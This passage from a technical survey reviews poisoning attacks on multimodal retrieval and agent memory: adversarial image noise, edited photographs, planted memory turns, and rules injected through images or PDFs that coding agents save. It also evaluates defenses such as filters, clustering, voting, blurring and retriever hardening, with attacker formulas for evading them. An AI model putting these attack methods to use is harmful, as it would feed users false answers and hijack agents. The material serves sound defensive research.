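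| Models the attacker optimized on | Planted page ranked first | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| Target retriever and target generator | 76% | 0.87 |
| Target retriever, different generator | 76% | 0.45 |
| Different retriever, target generator | 0% | 0.85 |
| Both different | 0% | 0.46 |
| Both different, ensemble of surrogates | 0% | 0.47 |

An answer match of about 0.45 probably means the attack had no effect, because the true and false answers address the same question and so have similar embeddings. In the universal attack, where the attacker's reply is a fixed refusal, the match fell to about zero with a different generator.

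The table therefore shows no transfer, although the paper calls the second and third rows "component-wise transfer". The retriever scores pages without using the generator, so changing the generator can't affect the 76%. Changing the generator did remove the page's influence on the answer, and changing the retriever reduced retrieval to zero, so an attacker who guesses only one of the two components doesn't change the answer.

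The failure to transfer is not surprising, because CLIP, GME and ColPali are very different models. The 8/255 limit on pixel changes, half the 16/255 that Zhang and colleagues allow, also leaves less room for noise that works on several models.

Including the target among the surrogates helped, but optimizing for several models at once could weaken the attack on individual models. When the attacker optimized one page on all three retrievers and all three generators, the page ranked first every time on CLIP, 40% of the time on ColPali and never on GME. With exact knowledge of the target, the rate on GME was 60% to 80%. In the universal attack, the ensemble image produced the refusal with an answer match of 0.88 to 0.90 on Qwen2.5-VL, but only 0.07 to 0.14 on the other two generators. The attack summed the models' losses without a variance penalty, which would have penalized such an uneven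 result.

Images from commercial generators need no surrogate, but they too tended to either rank first or have a high answer match, not both. For a single question, pages made by Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in 60% to 100% of cases, but their answer match was 0.40 to 0.55, close to the level of no effect. Pages made by GPT-5 had an answer match of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 but ranked first in only 20% to 40% of cases.

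The system retrieved Ha and colleagues' generated pictures, which were made without a surrogate, for 36.0% of MMQA questions. An attacker would have little reason to build noise on a surrogate unless the resulting images were retrieved more often. The version of *Poisoned-MRAG* that plants a copy of the user's photograph also needs no surrogate.

### Encoders in agent memory

Bouzidi and colleagues report much better transfer with LUCID. Four of their five memory systems search with GME by default, so most of their main results involve a retriever outside the CLIP-type surrogates. They also ran three of the systems with other encoders. With GME, these systems retrieved the planted turn at least 80% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 45% to 60% of cases. With SigLIP, retrieval fell to between 15% and 45% on two of them.

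Shared training would predict the opposite. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned to match pictures with captions and differs mainly in its loss function, while GME is built on a vision-language model. *One Pic is All it Takes* found no transfer to GME. The most likely explanation is that much of LUCID's success with GME came from the user's message, which resembles the later question, since GME can embed a picture together with its text.

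Image resizing may also have contributed. The memory systems shrank each picture to at most 224 pixels a side before passing it to GME, and standard CLIP models with the surrogates' architecture also take 224-pixel inputs. The noise therefore reached GME at about the scale the attacker had designed it for.

*MemVenom* optimizes its trigger patch on one image retriever and tests whether it transfers to others. Recall was strong when the optimization and test retrievers matched, and the paper describes it as "non-trivial" when they differed. The trigger has an advantage over hub images because the same patch appears in the same place in both the stored screenshot and the agent's current screen. Even an encoder the attacker has never seen should therefore embed the two screenshots somewhat closer together.

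### Noise and closed generators

Bouzidi and colleagues also tested LUCID on five commercial generators, with UniversalRAG as the memory system. The table gives injection results as counts inferred from the percentages and includes the control with the real target picture.

| Generator | Poisoning: picture retrieved | Poisoning: success | Answers judged correct, before and after poisoning | Injection: noisy picture | Injection: real target picture |
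|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7% | 75.7% | 71.4%, 58.1% | 39 of 80 | 45 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2% | 89.2% | 75.2%, 59.6% | 9 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 85.7% | 81.7%, 67.5% | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8% | 6.0% | 55.2%, 47.5% | 9 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2% | 89.2% | 82.6%, 73.9% | 10 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

For four of the five models, the poisoning success rate again adds little information beyond the retrieval rate, so the drop in correct answers, 8 to 16 percentage points, is more informative.

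Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception, describing the attacker's target in only 6.0% of cases even though the memory system retrieved the altered picture about as often as with other generators. Its accuracy still fell by about 8 points, so the noise seems to have disturbed its answers without directing them toward the target.

The injection attack appears to work much better against the same model, with 9 successes out of 16. But the planted answer to half of those questions is "yes", so a model that said "yes" to all eight and got one planted name right would also score 9. The attack succeeded against Claude less often on questions for which the planted turn was retrieved (52.1%) than on all questions (56.3%), so some of the counted successes occurred without the planted turn. Bouzidi and colleagues cite this gap as a sign that the generator resists the attack, but it is better evidence that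 the test counts some answers the attack didn't cause.

*MemVenom* tested its attack on a newer closed model, GPT-5.4. End-to-end success averaged 74.5% across three agent frameworks and four malicious goals, slightly above the 71.6% average for all four models tested. However, the attack plants the malicious goal in plain text alongside the noise, and the test that separated their effects covered only an open Qwen model, so the noise's contribution on GPT-5.4 is unknown.

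### When the noisy picture beat the real one

In the injection tests, the noisy picture outperformed the real target on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that the noisy picture makes these models act on the planted content more readily than the real target does. That would be surprising, because the noise is only meant to imitate the target.

The noisy picture beat the real one by two questions on GPT-4.1 and three on Gemini, but the samples are far too small to show that it is more effective. If the two kinds of picture were equally effective, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 48% on Gemini. The success rates on GPT-4.1 were 69% and 81%, and reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take roughly 190 questions for each kind of picture. On GPT-4o-mini, which had 80 questions, the real picture did better.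 Over all five generators, the noisy picture succeeded in 80 of 144 attempts and the real one in 82.

The two conditions also differ in more than the picture. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers wrote a new description of each real target picture and generated new questions from it, so the two conditions may not have used the same questions. The paper reports nearly identical retrieval rates, which is true for GPT-4.1 (93.8% in both conditions) but not for Gemini, where the system retrieved the noisy picture's turn for 93.8% of questions and the real picture's turn for only 75.0%. This gap could explain Gemini's result even if the model treated both kinds of picture the same way.

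### How current the tested models are

The five generators in the LUCID tests date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Studies of attacks on stored images tested more recent closed models, but with different payloads. Liang and colleagues used edited photographs against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and *MemHarmBench* used readable requests against Claude Haiku 5.5. Neither attack needs transfer. For attacks that depend on noise alone, the evidence includes no closed generator released after 2025. The newest of the LUCID generators, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the one that rarely described the attacker's target.

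Old encoders will probably stay in use longer than old generators, because a company can switch generators by changing one setting but must embed every stored item again to switch encoders. Anyone can also keep running a public encoder after its maker has moved on. The large CLIP model in *One Pic is All it Takes* had 7.2 million downloads in the month before October 16, 2025, years after its release. If a system still uses such a model, the attacker can optimize against the encoder directly and needs no transfer for retrieval.

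Commercial embedding services are a larger gap in the evidence, because none of the works discussed here tests planted images on a current commercial service that embeds images and text together. Zhang and colleagues mention Google's Vertex AI embeddings, which the furniture retailer Wayfair uses, as a service that an attacker could query repeatedly to refine a hub, but they ran their query attack only on the four public encoders.

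## Text-retrieval defenses on corpora with images

Most defenses against corpus poisoning are designed for text. Each relies on a trace that planted text tends to leave, such as odd wording or several passages that agree too closely. A planted image may leave a different trace or none.

### One planted passage against five defenses

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested five text defenses against an attacker who plants a single item per question, as in the work of Liang and colleagues. The planted passage names the correct answer, dismisses it as a common misconception and gives a false one instead. They kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, and the generator received five passages. The table shows the attack's success rates, averaged over six models and three question collections. It also includes results for the simpler passage from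 *PoisonedRAG*, which only asserts the false answer.

| Defense | What it does | *PoisonedRAG*, one passage | *DenialRAG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.6% | 75.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites the question before the search | 48.5% | 67.1% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be skeptical of retrieved text | 30.3% | 46.6% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters the passages and drops those that conflict with the model's knowledge or with other passages | 49.7% | 44.1% |
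| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 30.8% | 47.3% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages and takes a vote | 18.9% | 18.0% |

RobustRAG did best by a wide margin. Most of the remaining attack successes were on HotpotQA, whose questions need two sources. There, Mistral-7B gave the attacker's answer to 34% to 39% of the questions, regardless of which of the study's five attacks was used. Many of these successes probably come from the model's own mistakes or from the scoring, which counts any reply that contains the false answer.

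### Filters that read words

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, calculate it for a text $R$ with words $r_i$ as

$$f(R)=-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i}\log p(r_i\mid r_{0:i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each word after the ones before it. (Perplexity usually means the exponential of this number.) Strings that an attacker optimizes word by word score high because they look like gibberish. An average over the whole text can hide a short stretch of gibberish in front of a fluent passage, so Cheng and colleagues split each text in two. They discard it if the two halves differ unusually, or if either half scores unusually high.

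Perplexity filters miss fluent planted documents. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) compared two ways of writing a planted document. Documents optimized word by word had a median perplexity of about 32,000, and all of them were caught by a filter set to flag 1% of genuine documents. Documents made of ordinary sentences that repeated the question's phrasing and added a false claim had a median of 33, compared with 41 for genuine text, and the filter caught none.

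A perplexity filter works only on text, so it can check an image's caption but not the image. Ha and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false captions for their localized attack, and the filter detected none of their planted entries. Feature squeezing, which simplifies an image and checks whether a model's output changes, also detected none by itself. A detector that flagged an entry if either signal looked abnormal caught 10.4% of the localized entries made without access to the retriever and 7.2% of the optimized ones. For the two global attacks, the rates were 3.2% and 4.0%. The detector's threshold allowed 5% false alarms, so flagging 5% of entries at random would have done about as well against the global attacks. It's unclear what these rates count, because all four are multiples of 1/125, which matches the 125 MMQA questions, but the global attacks plant only one or five entries.

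Ha and colleagues also used CLIP to check whether each image matched its caption, and this detected nothing either. In the localized attack, the image generator draws the picture from the caption, so the two match. The global attack optimizes the image to be closer to text embeddings in general, which also brings it closer to its caption.

Checking the meaning of a text works better, provided the attacker's text states the falsehood. Liang and colleagues tested this on 180 cases, using a detector from OpenAI's Guardrails software to look for malicious instructions and then a second model to fact-check the text against the web. The check blocked every text from PoisonedEye, because that attack relies on injected instructions. It also often blocked texts from PoisonedRAG and MM-POISONRAG, which state the false claim openly.

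The attacker in *Vis-Poison* supplies no text, so Liang and colleagues checked captions that GPT-5.4 wrote for the edited photographs. The check blocked 41 of 180 captions (22.78%). Their comparison doesn't include captions of the unedited photographs, so some of those 41 may be false alarms. If the blocked cases were otherwise typical, the check would lower the attack's end-to-end success rate from about 58% to 45%.

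### How the item matches the question

Paraphrasing the question helps only if the attacker tuned the planted item to one exact wording. An edited photograph of the lighthouse a question asks about, for example, isn't tuned to any wording. A good paraphrase also has nearly the same embedding as the original question, so an item close to one is usually close to the other. Paraphrasing had little effect in the *DenialRAG* tests, and Ha and colleagues found that both of their attacks lowered retrieval and accuracy about as much with it as without it.

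Cheng and colleagues also discard texts that are unusually similar to the question, reasoning that attackers make their texts more similar to it than genuine texts are. Optimized images can be unusually similar to the question too. In Ha and colleagues' analysis, the planted images were 31.2% more similar to the questions than the correct images on MMQA, and 40.7% more similar on WebQA. A defender would have to set the threshold using genuine search results rather than random stored items, since nearly any good match is closer to a question than a random item is. The filter would still miss edited photographs, whose embeddings stay near those of the originals.

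### Clusters of planted items

*GuardRAG* relies on several planted passages making the same false claim and therefore lying close together. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten passages instead of five, drop near-duplicates and sort the rest into clusters. Among clusters with at least three members, they remove the one with the highest suspicion score:

$$S(C)=\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\log(|C|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

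Here $\mu$ is the center of cluster $C$, $|C|$ its number of members and $\sigma$ their average distance from the center, while $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Clusters score higher when they are larger, more compact and more relevant to the question. With three planted passages per HotpotQA question and Llama-2-13B as generator, the defense cut attack success from 76% to 3% and raised accuracy from 22% to 86%.

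An attacker who plants only one image per question cannot create a cluster of three planted items, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their defense weakens when few planted items are retrieved. *Poisoned-MRAG* and *Spa-VLM* plant five pairs per question, so clustering is more likely to work against them. One version of *Poisoned-MRAG* reuses the user's own photograph, so removing near-duplicate images might leave only one of the five. That would be too few for a cluster, but the attacker would also lose the other places in the retrieved results.

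Clustering could do harm in a photo archive. Several photographs of the same lighthouse from the same angle form a compact, highly relevant group, which is what the score penalizes. An edited copy would probably join that group. Nearly all of Liang and colleagues' edited photographs stayed within a cosine distance of 0.2 of their originals under shared-embedding retrieval. For embeddings of length 1, this equals a straight-line distance of

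$$\sqrt{2\times0.2}\approx0.63$$

and *GuardRAG* allows clustering thresholds of up to 0.702. The two studies used different encoders, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the defense would keep or remove the true and false pictures together. A test on text points to the same risk. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, the defense removed 35.6% of the genuine passages, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 72%.

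### Isolation and voting

RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage or small group of passages separately and then combines the answers, so one planted passage can't influence how the model reads the others. It relies on planted items being a minority of the items that contain an answer.

Suppose the harbour museum's system retrieves five images for the question about the lighthouse door and shows them to the generator one at a time. For each image, the generator names a color or replies that it can't tell, and the system answers with the most common color. One of the five images is planted and shows a red door. The table shows how the vote depends on how many of the other four show the real green door.

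| Genuine photographs of the door | Images that don't show the door | Votes if the generator reads every image correctly | Chance that red wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Green 4, red 1 | Under 1% |
| 3 | 1 | Green 3, red 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 2 | Green 2, red 1 | 11% |
| 1 | 3 | Green 1, red 1 | 41% |
| 0 | 4 | Red 1 | 70% |

The last column allows for mistakes, using the average rates from *Vis-Poison*: 83.6% correct answers from a genuine photograph and 69.8% attacker's answers from a planted one. The column assumes that the readings are independent, that a misread genuine photograph never adds a vote for red, and that a coin toss settles ties. With one genuine photograph, for example, red wins if the genuine photograph produces no vote, or if the vote is tied and the coin favors red:

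$$0.698\times\Big(0.164+\frac{0.836}{2}\Big)\approx0.41$$

Voting therefore protects the museum well if its archive has three or four photographs of the door, but not at all if the planted image is the only one that shows it. Requiring at least two matching votes would prevent a single planted image from winning, but the system could then no longer answer any question that depends on one photograph.

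Image corpora often have only one source for a fact. Each MMQA question in Ha and colleagues' tests has a single correct image-text pair, and many WebQA questions have two. *One Pic is All it Takes* uses collections in which each question about artificial intelligence has exactly one relevant page and questions about restaurant reports have 2.5 on average. The last three rows of the table cover most of these cases.

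Voting also fails when the attacker plants enough items to win the vote. Jiao and colleagues tested RobustRAG with Llama-2-13B on Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries. RobustRAG cut attack success from 68% to 30% when the attacker planted three passages, but only from 80% to 76% with five. None of the works discussed here reports RobustRAG's performance on planted images.

### The model's own knowledge

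AstuteRAG relies on a conflict between the retrieved evidence and what the model already knows. On Natural Questions, it lowered the success rate of *DenialRAG* from 69% to 8% with GPT-5.2 but only from 89% to 77% with Mistral-7B. With GPT-5-mini, the rate fell only from 79% to 68%, so model size or quality doesn't fully explain the difference.

The *Vis-Poison* results give a rough limit on how much such a defense could achieve against edited photographs. For about 31% of the questions (62.4% of 49.3%), the planted image overrode a correct answer that the generator could give on its own. A perfect defense would prevent these cases and lower the attacker's success rate from 69.8% to about 39%. On the hard questions, which the generators could rarely answer on their own, the rate would drop only from 76.4% to about 62%.

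A model is unlikely to know the color of a museum's door in a small harbour town, and its training data lacks most private company documents. If the museum had repainted the door, a defense that favored what the model learned in training could reject the genuine new photograph.

### Retrieving more items

Retrieving more items relies on clean items that contradict the planted one. Cheng and colleagues offer a guarantee for their combination of a wider search with their filters. It assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of the $k$ texts it receives are clean. If $x$ is the share of poisoned texts in the database multiplied by the chance that one passes the filters, they state that accuracy is at least

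$$1-e^{-ck},\qquad c=\tfrac13\big(\tfrac12-x\big)^2x$$

The guarantee is weak even when its assumptions hold. The constant $c$ is at most 1/162, at $x=1/6$, so the guaranteed accuracy with five texts is never more than 3%. The guarantee also weakens as $x$ approaches zero, which is when the system should be safest.

The assumption behind the guarantee fails for pictures. When Liang and colleagues gave the generators three images, two of them clean, attack success fell by an average of only about 7 percentage points, ranging from 3.3 for a Qwen model to 11.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Nothing in a clean photograph of an unrelated street contradicts the red door. Jiao and colleagues saw a similarly small effect in text, where using ten passages instead of five without filtering lowered attack success only from 76% to 74%.

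Pixel noise is more fragile. *One Pic is All it Takes* tests it with the generator SmolVLM. On CLIP, the poisoned images produced an answer match of 0.93 to 1.00 when they were the only retrieved page. The match fell to about zero when the generator received five pages, because the attacker had optimized the images for a single page and the other four changed the input. When the attacker instead simulated five pages during optimization, using a tenth of the collection, the match on CLIP recovered to 0.57 for the targeted attack and 0.54 for the universal one, with some runs reaching 1.00. On ColPali and GME, even the adapted images had practically no effect among five pages.

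### Judging the finished answer

Shereen and colleagues also had a vision-language model score each exchange on whether the retrieved images were relevant to the question, and whether the reply was faithful to the images and answered the question. With Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3 as judge, attacked exchanges scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on average, where 1 is the best score. SmolVLM was a much weaker judge and gave targeted attacks 0.63 for image relevance.

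When the attacker knew the judge and added its verdict to the optimization, the scores from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 rose to between 0.79 and 1.00. The paper's conclusion that a judge can't make the system more robust is too strong, because images optimized against other judges still scored close to zero with these two. A judge that the attacker can't identify would therefore have caught the attacks. Such a judge would be much less useful against an edited photograph that is relevant to the question and supports the false reply.

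A system can apply a similar consistency check when it writes to memory. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that this check could expose their poisoning mode, where the old text still describes the original picture, but not their injection mode, where nothing in the entry contradicts the altered picture. This holds if the check uses only the stored text and embedding. If a different captioning model described the picture and the noise didn't mislead it, its caption would not match the stored one.

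### The limits of checks at upload

A system can also inspect items before it stores them. *Coverage Is Not Containment* attacks Pathak and Sharma's own earlier hub check, which quarantines a new document if too many test queries would return it. All the paper's experiments use English text.

The attacker places ten documents in a tight group around one target question $q^{*}$. Few other questions would return any of them, so each passes the check. If the question lies so close to the center $\mu$ of all questions that the check would flag a document there, the attacker moves the documents slightly away from the center:

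$$d=\frac{q^{*}-\beta\mu}{\lVert q^{*}-\beta\mu\rVert}$$

For such questions, a median $\beta$ of 0.20 was enough, and the document kept a similarity of 0.986 to the target. The ten documents filled an average of 9.96 of the top ten places. When Pathak and Sharma wrote the documents as ordinary text and passed the results to a model, Qwen2.5-7B, the model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions.

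Two further checks looked at whole batches of new documents. One flagged documents that were too similar to each other, and the other flagged documents that the same test queries would return. The attacker responded by spreading the group out a little, and still held about 4.5 of the ten places. Pathak and Sharma then prove a limit for every check that sees only the new documents and the test queries:

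$$\text{share of attacks caught}-\text{share of honest batches flagged}\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal A,\mathcal B)$$

TV is the total variation distance between attack batches $\mathcal A$ and honest batches $\mathcal B$. It is 0 if the two have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.05, a check that flags 1% of honest batches can catch at most 6% of attacks.

The inequality is standard, so the argument depends on how small the distance is. A trained classifier perfectly separated attack batches from genuine uploads, including uploads on niche topics. It did no better than chance only when Pathak and Sharma moved the embeddings of batches of real documents to the kind of location that the attack uses. Against a stream of honest uploads that included these batches, it caught 4.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They argue that location shows only that a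 topic is new to the collection, and honest uploads can also be on new topics. This argument is reasonable, but the honest uploads in the decisive test were constructed, and the paper doesn't establish how often real ones land in such locations.

An edited photograph, such as one in which a door's color was changed, has nearly the same embedding as the unedited original, which is an honest upload. A check based on embeddings could therefore hardly flag one without also flagging the other. By contrast, noise that turns an image into a universal hub makes the image's location suspicious, because it moves the image toward the text queries, where ordinary images are rare.

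Pathak and Sharma propose a detector that runs when users search. It flags a question if most of its results are new documents that hardly any other question retrieves. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads on new topics, it caught every attack at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They list several ways to evade it, such as adding documents slowly, targeting popular questions and sending fake queries to simulate demand. It may also work less well on images, because a single planted image is only one of several results, and many genuine photographs answer only one question.

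## Defenses that inspect images, sources and memory writes

A system can stop a planted picture at several points. It can inspect the picture at upload, clean it before a model captions it, or rank it lower in search results. The generator can rely on other evidence. An agent can also avoid saving what it read in the picture, or avoid acting on the saved content in a later session.

### Forgery detection at upload

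Forgery detectors look for traces that editing leaves in the pixels, such as a region whose noise doesn't match the rest of the photograph. Liang and colleagues ran one of them, TruFor, on 180 of their edited photographs, and it blocked seven (3.89%). By default, TruFor flags images that score above 0.5, and the edited photographs averaged 0.109.

The editing model may have redrawn the whole picture, which would leave no mismatched region to find. Liang and colleagues report no scores for unedited photographs, so it is unclear whether seven detections exceed the false-alarm rate, or whether a lower threshold would separate edited photographs from unedited ones. The caption check blocked 41 of the same 180 images, so the two checks together would stop at most 48 (27%).

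A forgery detector also can't determine whether a picture answers the question correctly. An unedited photograph of a lighthouse in the wrong town contains no forgery to detect, and the detector may flag the many accurate pictures that photographers have retouched.

### Blurring and compressing before captioning

Pixel noise is easier to remove than a false detail. Bouzidi and colleagues tested two simple filters against LUCID's injection mode, cleaning each altered picture before a model captioned it. They used GPT-4o-mini as the generator and ran the test on the four memory systems that keep raw pictures.

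| Filter | Successes out of 64 | Success rate | Planted turn still retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 35.9% | 75–100% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 4 | 10 | 15.6% | 88–100% |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 12 | 18.8% | 81–100% |

The counts follow from the percentages, which are multiples of one-sixteenth for each system. If the 64 attempts were independent, a drop from 23 to 10 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, but they probably aren't, since the four systems seem to have received the same 16 questions. The two-question difference between blur and JPEG is no reason to prefer either.

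These rates may understate how well the filters worked, because LUCID's tests probably count some answers that the noise didn't cause. The systems still retrieved the planted turns, probably by their text.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. If the noise raises or lowers each pixel by 16 at random, the ups and downs mostly cancel. With a blur whose standard deviation is $\sigma=4$ pixels, the typical remaining change is

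$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{4\pi\sigma^2}}=\frac{16}{\sqrt{201}}\approx1.1$$

The lighthouse and its door are much larger than the blur, so they remain recognizable. JPEG compression also discards fine variation of this kind.

The filter has to run before captioning because blurring an image afterward can't correct a false caption. The system should also embed and keep the cleaned copy, since passing the original to the generator later would reintroduce the noise. This test did not include Mem0, which depends most on captions.

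An attacker who expects a filter can build the noise to survive it. With $t_1,\dots,t_m$ for possible filters, such as blurs of different strength, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{sim}\big(E_v(t_j(x+\delta)),\,E_v(x^{*})\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Coarse patterns survive blurring better than fine ones. If the noise raises a whole block of 32 by 32 pixels by 16, a blur of radius 4 leaves the center of the block almost unchanged. Coarse noise also gives the attacker fewer independent changes to make. The hubs that Zhang and colleagues hardened in this way lost much of their strength but still worked on about a quarter of queries. Bouzidi and colleagues themselves doubt that blur and JPEG would stop newer, stealthier attacks.

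Bouzidi and colleagues report that the blur filter has a negligible effect on the agents' general answers. The same filter would do more harm to an index of page screenshots, because a blur that strong makes small print unreadable.

### Training the retriever to demote poisoned items

In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) change how the retriever embeds images and leave the images themselves unchanged. They reason that a genuine item ranks high because its content fits the question, whereas a poisoned item ranks high because the encoder is too sensitive to small pixel changes. Reducing that sensitivity should therefore lower the poisoned item's score without changing the genuine item's.

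They add a few trainable vectors, called soft prompts, to each layer of the image and text encoders and keep all the original parameters fixed. Layer $\ell$ of $L$ receives

$$m_\ell=2^{\lceil 3\ell/L\rceil-1}$$

vectors, which gives one in each layer of the first third, two in the middle third and four in the last. A 12-layer encoder gets 28 in total. The additions amount to less than 1% of the retriever's parameters.

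Training sets an attacker against a defender. For each of 5,000 sample questions, the attacker takes a harmless image $I_0$, picks the false text $T^-$ that scores best and adds noise to raise the score further. The defender then adjusts the soft prompts $\theta$ to push the result down:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(\theta;\,q,d^+,\tilde d)\big],\qquad \tilde d=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\ T^-}\ s_\theta\big(q,(I_0+\delta,\,T^-)\big)$$

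Here $s_\theta$ is the retriever's score with the prompts in place, $d^+$ is the genuine item and $\tilde d$ the poisoned one. Because the attacker rebuilds its items at every step, the defender can't simply memorize a fixed set. The main part of the loss $\mathcal L$ compares scores, with $\tau=0.07$:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d}e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over poisoned items and the genuine answers to other questions. In one test, training lowered the average similarity of clean items from 0.67 to 0.64 and that of poisoned items from 0.68 to 0.53. For one clean and one poisoned item at these values, the loss falls from 0.77 to 0.19. Another term penalizes moving clean embeddings from their original positions, so that ordinary searches keep working.

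The table shows how often the system returned the attacker's answer, and its last column gives the share of answers that match those produced with an unpoisoned corpus. Liu, Lai and colleagues adapted RoCLIP, an earlier method, to re-rank results by how well image and text match.

| Attack | Questions from | No defense | RoCLIP | DSPrompt | Answers unchanged, no defense and DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
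| *PoisonedEye*, class version | Places365 | 81.2% | 26.0% | 6.7% | 17.7%, 93.2% |
| *PoisonedEye*, class version | ImageNet | 62.7% | 32.3% | 4.4% | 39.8%, 95.4% |
| *MM-PoisonRAG*, global | WebQA | 87.0% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 14.7%, 80.2% |
| *Poisoned-MRAG*, clean-label | InfoSeek | 60.0% | 58.0% | 12.0% | 30.0%, 70.0% |

Only the *PoisonedEye* attack resembles the one in training, so the other two rows are evidence that the defense carries over to different attacks. Under the clean-label attack, poisoned items ranked first in 18% of cases, which contradicts the paper's claim of single-digit percentages on all four benchmarks. The attacker's answer came back in two-thirds of those cases, about the same share as without the defense. The defense therefore reduces how often poisoned items are retrieved, but not how often they produce the attacker's answer once retrieved.

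Planting ten items instead of one left the success rate on Places365 at 6.7%. The gradual increase in prompt length seems to matter little. In a smaller test, attack success was 15% with the gradual increase and 16% with either the same number of prompts in every layer or the order reversed.

Deploying the defense requires embedding the whole collection again. Each question also took 1.85 times as long to process in the tests (6.7 seconds instead of 3.6).

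The tests don't appear to include an attacker who optimizes noise against the finished, defended encoder, although training simulates one. The generator also received only the text of the retrieved items, so every false answer came from text, and the tests don't show how DSPrompt handles an image that itself contains the false answer. DSPrompt probably can't stop an edited photograph, because the photograph ranks highly by being relevant.

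Bouzidi and colleagues tried a simpler defense that discarded any retrieved memory whose similarity to the question was below 0.10. Planted memories are designed to match the question well, and the attack still succeeded in 20 of 64 attempts. The filter also lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

### Deciding which evidence to trust

A system can also let doubtful items through and decide at the end whether to use them. Eletter and colleagues tested this on QIMG-7, their benchmark of correct and corrupted evidence. Their defense, source-aware trust resolution, first generates one answer from the model's own knowledge, one from the retrieved text, and one from text and image together. The "sources" are these three, and the method doesn't check who supplied an item.

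A model then reads the question, the text, the image's title and caption, and the three answers. It rates the text and proposes which answer to use. In the best version, whenever the rating is "conflicting", "suspicious" or "weak", a fixed rule overrides the proposal and the system answers from the model's own knowledge. The table gives the average factual-support score out of 100 with GPT-4o mini.

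| Method | Correct text | False text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 76.8 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| All retrieved evidence | 90.8 | 49.0 | 69.9 |
| Check on the text alone | 83.6 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Source-aware resolution | 88.1 | 75.1 | 81.6 |

The average treats false text as if it turned up for half of all questions. If it turns up for a share $p$, the resolver does better than using all the evidence only when

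$$88.1(1-p)+75.1p>90.8(1-p)+49.0p,$$

which means when $p$ is above about 9%. For the check on the text alone, the share is about 21%. A system that rarely retrieves false text would lose accuracy with either method, at the price of three extra model calls per question for the resolver.

The gains come almost entirely from falling back on the model's own knowledge, which the resolver did in 98.9% of cases when the text was false. The resolver therefore depends on the model being able to answer the question unaided and to recognize bad text. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision in every role, the resolver scored 25.5 on false text, compared with 37.6 for using everything.

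The defense offers little protection against corrupted images. The model that rates the evidence never receives the pixels, and the final rule ignores that model's rating of the image. Removing the image rating changed the score on false text by at most 1.2 points in one of the four question sets. Corrupted images did little damage in this benchmark, and two annotators found only 66.1% of them visually plausible. In the harbour museum's archive, where no text mentions the lighthouse door, the rule would probably class the text as weak and discard the true photograph along with the false one.

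IRAG, which Luo, Feng and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, is closer to the isolation and voting methods for text. Liang and colleagues say it isolates the retrieved image-text entries to reduce the influence of poisoned text. Liu, Lai and colleagues say it also checks the images, matches them with their text, and needs several redundant references per question. Neither group tested it against an attack. It may have the same weakness as voting because it needs redundant references, and a planted picture is often the only one that shows the detail in question.

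### Controlling what an agent saves

Checks on memory writes can block a memory before it influences the agent. Bouzidi and colleagues had a language model judge each new caption before the agent saved it. This didn't change attack success, because the judge received only a fluent, plausible sentence and had no image to compare it with. A judge that also received a blurred copy of the image might notice the mismatch, but they don't report testing this.

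A filter that rejects captions whose wording drifts too far, measured by word overlap, blocked 17 of 20 planted captions. On UniversalRAG, it cut retrieval of the planted turn from 93.8% of questions to 18.8%, and attack success from 43.8% to 18.8%. On the other three systems, attack success stayed the same or rose by one question, because the user's message was enough to retrieve the turn and these systems still stored the altered image.

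Huang and colleagues tested a defense against an agent copying rules from a document. A safety reminder before and after the user's request told the agent not to save rules from outside sources unless the user confirmed. The test covered only the rule about calendar invitations. Each rate in the table probably comes from 90 trials, 30 with each of three models.

| Agent | Source | Rule saved, no reminder | Rule saved, with reminder |
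|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Image | 65.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Code | PDF | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Code | Plain text | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| OpenClaw | Image | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw | PDF | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenClaw | Plain text | 100.0% | 66.7% |

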